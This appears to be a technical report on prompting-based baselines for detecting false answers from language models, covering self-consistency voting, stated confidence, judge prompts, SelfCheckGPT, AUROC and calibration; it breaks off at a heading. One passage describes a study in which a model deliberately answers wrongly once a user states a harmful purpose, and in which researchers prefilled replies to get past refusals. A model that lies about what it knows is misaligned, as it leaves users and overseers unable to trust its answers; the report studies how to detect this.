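# Self-consistency, chain-of-thought, few-shot and decomposed prompting as baselines for detecting false answers from language models

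## False answers, detectors and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns which continuations are likely by training on enormous amounts of text. A likely continuation is often true, but when it is false, it usually reads just as fluently. Researchers call such false text hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), uses the word for text that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. This includes summaries that stray from the document they summarize. This report covers only false answers to questions and ways to flag them.

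A detector is a procedure that flags false answers. It takes an answer from some model (the subject model) and returns a number, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be false. Some detectors are classifiers that engineers train on a model's internal workings. Others use only prompts. They ask the model the question again to see whether its answer changes, or show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Prompting takes little effort, so anyone who proposes a more elaborate detector has to show that it does better.

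### Mistakes and lies

An honest mistake is a false answer from a model that has no better one. In one of the survey's examples, a model says the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, when it is Riyadh. This is an honest mistake if the model gets the question wrong however anyone asks it, because it didn't learn a better answer in training.

An experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic provides an example of a lie. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) collected multiple-choice questions that the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers correctly when the user asks neutrally and incorrectly when the user announces a harmful purpose. One question is about tools for capturing WiFi logins, and the model picks the wrong option once the user adds that they want to steal a neighbor's password. Its correct answer to the neutral version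 is evidence that the error doesn't come from ignorance. The model often refuses such questions, so the researchers started its reply with an open parenthesis, which pushed it to choose a letter. From here on, a lie means a statement that contradicts what the model asserts or shows it believes when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive, though researchers dispute exactly what counts as a lie.

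The false answer alone doesn't show which of the two it is, and the difference matters a great deal for detection. If you ask the Saudi question ten times, with the usual randomness in how the model picks its words, a model without the fact may well give different answers, such as Jeddah, Dammam, Jeddah and Mecca, and the inconsistency reveals the mistake. If you ask the WiFi question ten times, the prompt includes the same stated purpose every time, so the model can give the same wrong letter all ten times, and a detector that counts agreement will accept it as correct.

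Asking the model to judge the statement afterwards has roughly the opposite strengths. It has a fair chance of catching the lie, since the model can produce the correct answer once the pressure is gone, but a poorer chance of catching the mistake, since the model still lacks the fact it was missing when it answered. These are only tendencies, and some honest mistakes are also repeated word for word when the model is asked again.

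### How often leading models guess

A model that lacks a fact can simply decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess instead. It covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, with 3,000 open-answer questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out every question the model got right. Of the rest, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

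hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

At the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right but guessed far more often than those two models. Its other scores on the test imply a rate of about 69%.

Google's rates have fallen quickly. In November 2025, when the benchmark was new, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's best model at the time. A revision of the test in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy, so figures from before and after it aren't exactly comparable.

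As The Decoder pointed out, a high hallucination rate is a sign of overconfidence more than of ignorance. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed wrongly at the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 10% of its answers would be false. The benchmark's net score, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, helps show how many false answers a user actually meets. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took that figure as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts.

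Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 58.5 right answers in every 100 questions, 4.5 wrong ones, and 37 that it declined or answered only in part. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right, but its net score of 46 implies 22 wrong, which is 69% of the 32 it did not get right. So of the questions that each model answered outright, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 7% wrong and Claude Fable 5.1 about 24%. The test is hard by design, and everyday questions should produce fewer errors. But nothing in the text marks the remaining errors, so a detector has to identify them.

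### Better answers and flagged answers

This report covers four kinds of prompting methods. Self-consistency asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt before the new case. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it gives an answer or a verdict. Decomposed questioning splits an answer into separate claims or sub-questions and checks each one.

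All of them can be used either to improve a model's answers or to detect false ones, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers the Saudi question five times, giving Riyadh three times and Jeddah twice. Someone who wants a better answer takes Riyadh because it is the majority answer. A detector uses the count itself, and since only three of the five samples agree, it treats the answer as somewhat suspect. Alansari and Luqman list self-consistency both among the techniques that reduce hallucination and among those that detect it.

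Success at improving a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee success at detecting its false answers, or the reverse. For example, a prompt might raise accuracy from 70% to 80% while every answer still expresses the same confidence. Users would then get fewer false answers but no help finding those that remain.

### What a detector has to work with

Black-box detectors use only text, the least a detector can work with. Anyone who can chat with a model can repeat a question or ask whether the answer is correct.

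Token probabilities are one step further inside the model. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it might write, and a low probability on the name "Jeddah" hints that the model could easily have written something else. Only some companies let customers see these probabilities. Activations, the numbers a network computes in its internal layers as it processes text, are further inside still. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can run one on a closed model.

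A trained detector also needs to learn from answers that somebody has already marked true or false. Alansari and Luqman note that detectors of this type are accurate but depend on high-quality annotation. Wang and colleagues allowed no labelled examples from their test settings, on the grounds that honesty matters most where people cannot check the answers themselves and therefore cannot label them. They did allow labels from unrelated material, such as lists of plain true and false facts, but it was an open question how well the training would carry over.

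Drawing ten samples also takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one. That is tolerable when an answer is a sentence long, but less so for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each sample.

A method that needs only text and a modest amount of computation makes a natural baseline for a new detector to beat. If a probe does no better than asking the model "is this true?", then its access to weights, labels and training gave it no advantage over one more question. This happened in the lie-detection experiments of Wang and colleagues, where asking the subject model to classify its own statements scored 0.82 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and their probes scored lower. The best technique they tried reached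 0.88, and it was also a prompt, put to a version of the model with extra training in honesty. Few-shot prompting needs a handful of labels and self-consistency needs extra samples, so a fair comparison has to count those requirements as well.

### AUROC

The scale in that comparison is AUROC, the commonest yardstick for detectors. Take one false answer and one true answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the false one the more suspicious score, with a tie counting as half:

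AUROC = P(false scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of false answers that a detector catches against the share of true answers it wrongly flags, as the cutoff for flagging an answer moves from strict to lax. The area under this curve equals the chance just described.

A small case can be done by hand. Five questions go to a model, several times each, and the score for each answer is the share of samples that agree with it. Three of the answers are correct, with agreement of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Two are false, with 0.8 and 0.4. Low agreement is the suspicious sign, so a pair is in the right order when the correct answer has the higher agreement. There are six pairs:

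| Correct answer | Against the false answer at 0.8 | Against the false answer at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | right order: 1 | right order: 1 |
| 0.8 | tie: ½ | right order: 1 |
| 0.6 | wrong order: 0 | right order: 1 |

The total is 4.5 out of 6, or an AUROC of 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring them all leaves it at 0.75. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores mean different things. Del and colleagues chose it for this reason, because the confidence numbers that models state are often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

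AUROC also depends on both the detector and the questions used to test it. When Del and colleagues asked three reasoning models to state their confidence, the average AUROC from a single sample was 0.79 on business questions and 0.57 on law questions, which is not far above guessing. Chance can affect the score substantially when the question set is small. On 60 competition mathematics problems, their AUROC was 0.66, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.08.

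### Calibration and answering only when confident

AUROC does not measure calibration. Confidence scores are calibrated when about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those scored 0.6 are correct, and so on. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives three correct answers confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and two false ones 0.96 and 0.95, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its average confidence is 97% when only 60% of the answers are correct. If it gives all five a confidence of 0.6, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer ties with every false one.

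Calibration matters once someone has to act on the score. Usually they set a cutoff, give the answers that score at or above it and withhold the rest. In the five-question example, the model is right 60% of the time if it answers everything. With a cutoff of 0.8 agreement, it answers three questions and gets two right. With a cutoff of 1.0, it answers one question and gets it right. Accuracy rises as the share of questions answered falls, and a higher AUROC generally means higher accuracy for the same share answered.

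The best cutoff depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero. Answering then beats declining on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the chance has to be above 90%. If a detector's scores are calibrated, these percentages can serve directly as cutoffs, but if the scores only rank answers well, the cutoff has to be found by testing on labelled answers, which may not be available.

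### False alarms when false answers are rare

Once a cutoff is set, a detector either flags an answer as false or doesn't. Accuracy, the share of answers it classifies correctly, is misleading when false answers are rare. If 2% of answers are false, a detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on true answers and the accuracy on false ones. The detector that never flags anything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

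Neither balanced accuracy nor AUROC depends on how common false answers are, so a detector can score well on both even when most of its flags are false alarms. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90, a bit better than the best result in Wang and colleagues' experiments, can catch 70% of false answers while flagging 10% of true ones if the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.80. On 1,000 answers of which 20 are false, it would catch 14 of the false answers but also flag 98 of the 980 true ones, so 98 of its 112 flags would be false alarms.

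The next table repeats the calculation with the error rates worked out above for questions the models answered outright, rounded to 70 in 1,000 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 240 in 1,000 for Claude Fable 5.1.

| False answers per 1,000 | False answers caught | True answers flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 88% |
| 70 | 49 | 93 | 65% |
| 240 | 168 | 76 | 31% |

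The detector is the same in every row, but as models make fewer errors, a larger share of its flags falls on true answers. A stricter cutoff helps somewhat. When the detector flags only 1% of true answers, it catches about 30% of the false ones. In the first row, that means 6 catches, about 10 false alarms and 14 missed false answers. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Ten needless checks matter little if each is a quick web search, but they matter more if a hospital sends every flagged answer to a doctor.

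## Self-consistency: counting how often repeated answers agree

Counting matching answers takes no labels, no token probabilities and no second prompt, which makes self-consistency about the easiest detector to build.

### From samples to a score

The method relies on randomness in how a model picks its words, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives practically the same answer every time and agreement can't help detect false answers. Researchers therefore sample at a temperature above zero, usually between 0.5 and 1.

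Each of the K samples comes from a fresh conversation, so no answer can influence another. The prompt usually gets the model to finish with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is 25", and a short program finds the phrase and ignores the reasoning before it. The program then counts. For any answer *a*,

agreement(*a*) = (number of samples that give *a*) / K

The majority answer is the one with the highest agreement, and that agreement is the confidence score. A detector should give higher scores to more suspect answers, so it reports 1 − agreement.

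That formula can also score an answer a user has already received. Suppose a chatbot has told a user that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, and eight fresh samples then give Riyadh six times and Jeddah twice. Riyadh has an agreement of 0.75, which looks fairly safe, but the answer the user received has an agreement of only 0.25. A system that hasn't replied yet can return Riyadh and report 0.75, but a system checking a reply already sent should use that reply's score, 0.25.

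The choice also affects published results, because voting removes some false answers before the detector scores anything, so the two set-ups test a detector on different errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement with both targets for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on hard science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) of 0.21 with whether the majority answer was right and 0.12 with the share of samples that were right. The second correlation was too low to distinguish from zero.

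### Origins

Self-consistency began as a way to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) had language models write out their reasoning on maths and common-sense questions. They sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most common answer, instead of using the single most probable one. In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Its single answer was 40, because it subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15. One sample subtracted both and got 25. Another calculated that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gave 25.

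Self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A version of GPT-3 gained the same 17.9 percentage points, while UL2, a much smaller model, gained only 3.2. Most of the improvement generally came within the first five or ten sampled answers.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also noticed that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that a model doesn't know the answer. The use of agreement to detect false answers comes from this side result on one set of maths problems. They pointed out that the method requires answers a program can match, such as numbers or option letters.

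### Why true answers should agree more often

There are often several correct ways to solve a problem, and they all give the same answer, as Henry's two routes to 25 do, whereas mistakes can give many different answers. A vote can therefore pick the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7% and the right answer wins. But if one wrong answer gets 40%, that answer wins, and drawing more samples only makes this more certain.

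Voting assumes that no single wrong answer is more popular than the right one. Detection also requires the model's false answers to get lower agreement than its true answers to other questions, because a detector compares answers across questions. A model could meet the first condition on most questions and still fail the second, for instance if the right answer wins narrowly on those questions and a wrong answer wins by a wide margin on the rest.

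Ten matching samples are closer to one witness questioned ten times than to ten witnesses. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model would give an answer, even if that answer is a falsehood it has learned. In the extreme case, the model gives the same false answer in every sample, and agreement cannot flag it.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered Qwen's chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions, but its overall accuracy rose from 34% to 37% because a few large gains outweighed the many losses. On the questions where agreement was highest, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. These are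 weak models on very hard questions, so the results are probably closer to a worst case than to typical performance.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. The same mixture of questions explains this pattern. For example, on a test of two-option questions, a model might have an 85% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 65% with one sample and 69% with a majority vote of five. With unlimited samples, the vote gets the first half all right and the second half all wrong, so accuracy falls to 50%.

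Researchers can measure whether mistakes scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculated the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. If three of five wrong samples agree and the other two match no other sample, then 3 of the 10 possible pairs match and the chance is 0.3. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could switch the reasoning on and off without changing the rest of the model.

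Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, the chance of wrong answers coinciding rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The pattern held on just the problems that the model got wrong repeatedly both with and without reasoning. Reasoning therefore weakens the assumption behind self-consistency, that wrong answers tend to differ, though it also leaves fewer mistakes to find. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

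Agreement usually gives some indication of whether an answer is right. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. Agreement correlated positively with the majority answer being right in every condition, with coefficients between 0.20 and 0.59. But it was a poor guide for the largest model, GPT-4.1. Agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of that model's GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a small check on newer Anthropic models, with ten samples on each of 48 questions, majority answers that met the same 0.8 cutoff were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was more consistent than Sonnet but slightly less accurate.

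On multiple-choice questions, repeated answers can agree partly because the model tends to choose options in certain positions. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer, judged by its content, in only 35% of cases.

Lucky guesses also limit how well agreement can detect false answers. Althoubi estimates that 53% of the right answers that the open model Gemma-3-12B gave on GPQA were lucky guesses. No detector that works from the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. At best, it ranks the other 47% of right answers above every false one and does no better than chance on the lucky ones, for an AUROC of 0.47 + ½ × 0.53, or about 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605, which is still disappointing but closer to this maximum than to a perfect score of 1.

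### Noise, sample size and temperature

With few samples, the score depends heavily on luck. If a model gives a certain false answer 70% of the time, the chance that five samples all give it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. In those cases, the detector will report perfect agreement even though the model answers differently 30% of the time. The next table gives the chance of a unanimous result for three underlying rates.

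| How often the model gives the answer | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 43% | 12% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |

The agreement score becomes less noisy only slowly as the number of samples, K, grows. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the underlying agreement rate. When p is 70%, the standard deviation is about 0.20 with five samples and 0.07 with forty, so cutting it to about a third takes eight times as many samples.

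Using too few samples can hide a good signal. Suppose a model gives each of its true answers 90% of the time and each of its false answers 70% of the time, and the detector scores an answer by the share of K fresh samples that match it. With unlimited samples, this score would separate true answers from false ones perfectly, but its AUROC is only 0.67 with two samples, 0.84 with eight and about 0.99 with forty. A low AUROC at small K may therefore mean that the detector had too few samples. It may also mean that the model repeats its false answers as often as its true ones, in which case more samples would not help.

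Majority votes are also subject to chance. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate that a model with a 60% chance of being right on two-option questions needs 40 samples before its majority answer is right 90% of the time.

Temperature changes how often the sampled answers agree. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a one-token answer has a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1 and its only rival has 30%, the first answer's probability rises to 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 60% at a temperature of 2. The effect on long answers is harder to predict, because temperature also acts on every token of the reasoning.

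Wang, Wei and colleagues found that the accuracy of voting changed little when they varied the temperature. But agreement scores fall as the temperature rises, because the samples vary more. A cutoff of 0.8 chosen at a temperature of 0.6 will be too strict at 1.0, so each cutoff has to be used at the temperature where it was chosen. The experiments in this section ran at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, so their raw agreement figures aren't directly comparable.

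### Agreement and stated confidence in reasoning models

Del and colleagues ran the fullest test on reasoning models, using three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other sciences and related subjects, and six that they group as humanities, including law and business. They drew ten samples per question, then repeatedly picked smaller sets of these at random to estimate how a detector would do with two, five or eight samples.

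They compared agreement with stated confidence, a number from 1 to 100 that the model writes after its answer to show how sure it is. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. Their third detector was the plain average of agreement and stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each detector, averaged over models and tasks.

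| Field | Detector | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Average of both | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Average of both | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
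| Humanities | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Average of both | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Agreement performs worse than stated confidence in every field when both use the same number of samples. Agreement across eight samples beats a single stated confidence by eight points in mathematics. In other fields the gain is only two or three points, which is small for eight times the computation.

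Combining agreement with stated confidence works much better than using either alone. In mathematics, averaging the two signals with two samples gives 0.842, higher than either signal reaches alone with eight. The relative weight of the signals hardly matters, as long as neither weight is zero. Combining them probably helps because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many answers tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues found that the two signals rank answers somewhat differently when there are few samples and more similarly as samples are added, which fits the large early gain and small later ones.

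Agreement beat stated confidence on some tasks. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, agreement scored 0.826 with two samples and 0.900 with eight, against 0.664 for one stated confidence and 0.817 for eight. But the set has only 60 problems, and gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of them right by majority vote, so its score depends on roughly one false answer. The law result is firmer because it covers 1,101 questions. Agreement scored 0.668 there with eight samples, against 0.594 for stated confidence. The models got about half the law questions right, and their stated confidence was little better than random numbers. With eight samples, agreement also led by less than one point in physics and engineering.

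Del and colleagues suggest why agreement might tell us less about reasoning models than about older ones. A model that writes a long chain of thought can try several solutions and discard most of them before it answers, so some of the doubt that would have appeared as disagreement between samples is resolved within each sample. They tested this by running gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort on the same token budget. With high effort, agreement was a markedly weaker signal of correctness in maths, physics and psychology, while stated confidence stayed about as strong.

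That comparison gives the high-effort version fewer samples because each one is longer, which makes its results noisier. Althoubi's experiment avoids this problem by drawing eight samples in both modes. Reasoning still lowered the AUROC of agreement, but by less. On MATH-500 it fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger, and on the other benchmarks it fell by about six points for both. The drop did not appear on every benchmark, and comparing different reasoning and non-reasoning models showed no such drop. Reasoning therefore probably weakens the signal from agreement somewhat, but most of it remains, and the length of each sample may be the bigger practical problem.

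Agreement also looks better in results for a non-reasoning model. Ding compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), the probability a model puts on the word "true" when asked whether its answer is true. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

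### What eight samples cost

The alternative to taking more samples is to show the model a question and an answer and ask it whether the answer is true, which is called a judge prompt. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens for each answer, eight samples take 80,000 tokens, which is 70,000 more than answering once.

A short judge prompt takes almost no compute by comparison. Taubenfeld and colleagues append it to the model's own reasoning, which the system has already processed, so the model only has to process about 20 new tokens and generate one. If the judge generates a long chain of thought of its own, the compute required is closer to that of a second sample.

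| Check on a 10,000-token answer | Extra tokens written | Extra tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more samples | 70,000 | the question, seven times |
| One more sample | 10,000 | the question, once |
| Judge that reasons at similar length | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Short judge prompt | 1 | about 20 |

Samples can run in parallel, so eight of them need not take eight times as long as one, but this doesn't reduce the cost of the tokens. When cost is measured in tokens, the alternative to a reasoning judge is one more sample, and Del and colleagues found the judge to be worse value. In mathematics, their best judge had an AUROC of 0.738, while a second sample combined with stated confidence had 0.842. A short judge prompt would be harder to beat on value, since a single extra sample costs thousands of times as much, but they did not test such a prompt.

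### Weighted votes

A plain vote counts a low-confidence sample as much as a high-confidence one. Suppose three samples answer 12 with a confidence of 0.4 each, and two answer 15 with a confidence of 0.9 each. The answer 12 wins a plain vote by 3 to 2, but 15 wins by 1.8 to 1.2 if each vote is weighted by its confidence.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested a refined version of this on nine open models and four sets of reasoning questions. They gave sample *i*, with confidence cᵢ, the weight

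wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

and chose the answer whose samples had the largest total weight. The constant τ, which they tuned on held-out questions, sets how much confidence counts. When it is very large, all the weights are equal and the result is an ordinary vote. When it is close to zero, the single most confident sample decides. With P(True) as the confidence, ten weighted samples did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, a saving of 46%. At equal numbers of samples, accuracy rose by about 1%.

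They also found that the best-calibrated confidence measure was the least useful for weighting votes. This can happen when confidence depends only on the question. Suppose a model is right in 95% of its samples on each easy question and 5% on each hard one, and its confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all the samples for a question get the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the vote. Weighted voting needs a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question, while a detector usually has to separate them across questions.

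Later results show little gain in accuracy from weighting the votes. Althoubi tried seven weighting schemes on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all, and none beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. The benchmarks had at most 500 problems, too few to confirm a gain of 1% reliably, but the average gain on the largest was only 0.15 percentage points. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a plain vote over 16 samples reached 78.6% accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and a weighted vote reached 79.1%.

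Picking the most confident sample's answer works less well than voting. It scored 77.8% in the same TriviaQA test, below the plain vote. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports about 80% for voting weighted by certainty and 74% for picking the most certain sample, both with 256 samples per question.

Confidence seems more useful for saving computation than for raising accuracy. *DeepConf*, a method from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), drops samples with low token-level confidence and stops early once the leading answer has 95% of the confidence. Its more aggressive setting typically matched a plain vote's accuracy with 19–96% fewer tokens, but it was less accurate on eight pairings of model and benchmark.

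### Shrinking returns

Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by only 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from several documents. That is one more correct answer out of 250 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many tokens. The study is small, and it used a second model to choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, but its gains are much smaller than the 17.9 points that PaLM gained in 2022. In Del and colleagues' experiments, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by about two points in each of the three fields.

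Detection improved more over the same range. In mathematics, the AUROC of agreement rose by nearly nine points between two samples and eight. Voting can add almost nothing to the accuracy of a model that is already right 98% of the time, but its users may still want to know which 2% of answers to distrust.

Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling as soon as the answers reach a consensus. It used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with no increase in wrong majority answers. The rule cuts the most samples on questions where the model is most consistent, and for GPT-4.1 these included many of the questions it got wrong.

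## Measuring agreement when answers are free text

Counting matching answers is easy with numbers and option letters but hard with sentences. A model that answers the same question three times might write "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". Exact matching finds no agreement among these answers, although all three mean the same thing. Sometimes a program can extract the short answer from each sentence first. But Malon and Zhu (2024) point out in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* that this doesn't work when the user needs the whole response, such as a summary.

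Researchers measure agreement between free-text answers in two main ways. SelfCheckGPT measures how well fresh samples support each sentence of a text. To compute semantic entropy, researchers group whole answers that mean the same thing and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) starts with a text that a model has written and draws 20 more responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. It then scores each sentence of the original, with higher scores for sentences that the samples support less. The paper tests five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples.

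BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are, using the vectors that a language model computes for their words. The detector finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one being checked, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1. This measures factual agreement only roughly, since "She was born in 1941" and "She was born in 1951" are very similar sentences.

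In the question-answering method, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another model answers them from the original text and then from each sample, and the score depends on how often the answers differ. The method is slow. Malon and Zhu report that it took 4.5 minutes for one example.

The n-gram method counts words, or short runs of words, across the samples and the original. It worked best when it counted single words and scored each sentence by its rarest word. Suppose 21 biographies of 185 tokens each, about 3,900 tokens in all, each give the same birth year once. The year's frequency is 21 in 3,900, which gives a score of 5.2, the negative logarithm of the frequency. A year that appears only in the original has a frequency of 1 in 3,900 and scores 8.3. An unusual synonym can also score high. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a framework from 2026, addresses this by adding up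 the frequencies of words whose vectors are nearly the same.

The fourth method uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies (entails) another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, calculated without the "neither" option and averaged over the samples.

The last method prompts a language model with one sample and one sentence, and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. This takes reading comprehension, but not the factual knowledge needed to answer a judge prompt, which asks whether the sentence is true.

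To test the methods, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individuals, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They judged 40% to be entirely made up, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain something false, averaged over cutoffs from strict to lax. A detector that guesses scores 73 out of 100, because 73% of all the sentences contain something false, so scores on this measure can't be compared with AUROC, where guessing always scores 0.5.

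| Method | Finding false sentences (guessing: 73.0) | Finding true sentences (guessing: 27.0) | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Inference model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3's least probable token, no samples | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.58 |

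The prompt and the inference model were clearly the best. The other three were worse at finding false sentences than a much simpler detector, which looks for the token to which GPT-3 assigned the lowest probability and needs no extra samples.

Many of the passages were completely invented, and such passages are relatively easy to catch. When Manakul and colleagues excluded these and looked only for entirely made-up sentences in the rest, the prompt scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 65.3. Samples can therefore partly substitute for a reference text.

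The prompt also takes a lot of compute. A passage has about eight sentences, so comparing each with 20 samples takes about 160 prompts. Using four samples worked nearly as well, with a passage-level correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.78.

The method depends heavily on the model that makes the comparison. Manakul and colleagues found that a smaller GPT-3 model and the first LaMA could not make the comparison reliably. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) tried the prompt on the same passages with four samples and three newer but small open models. The AUROC was 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.52 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.49 with Gemma 3 12B, so the last two did about as well as guessing.

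### Semantic entropy

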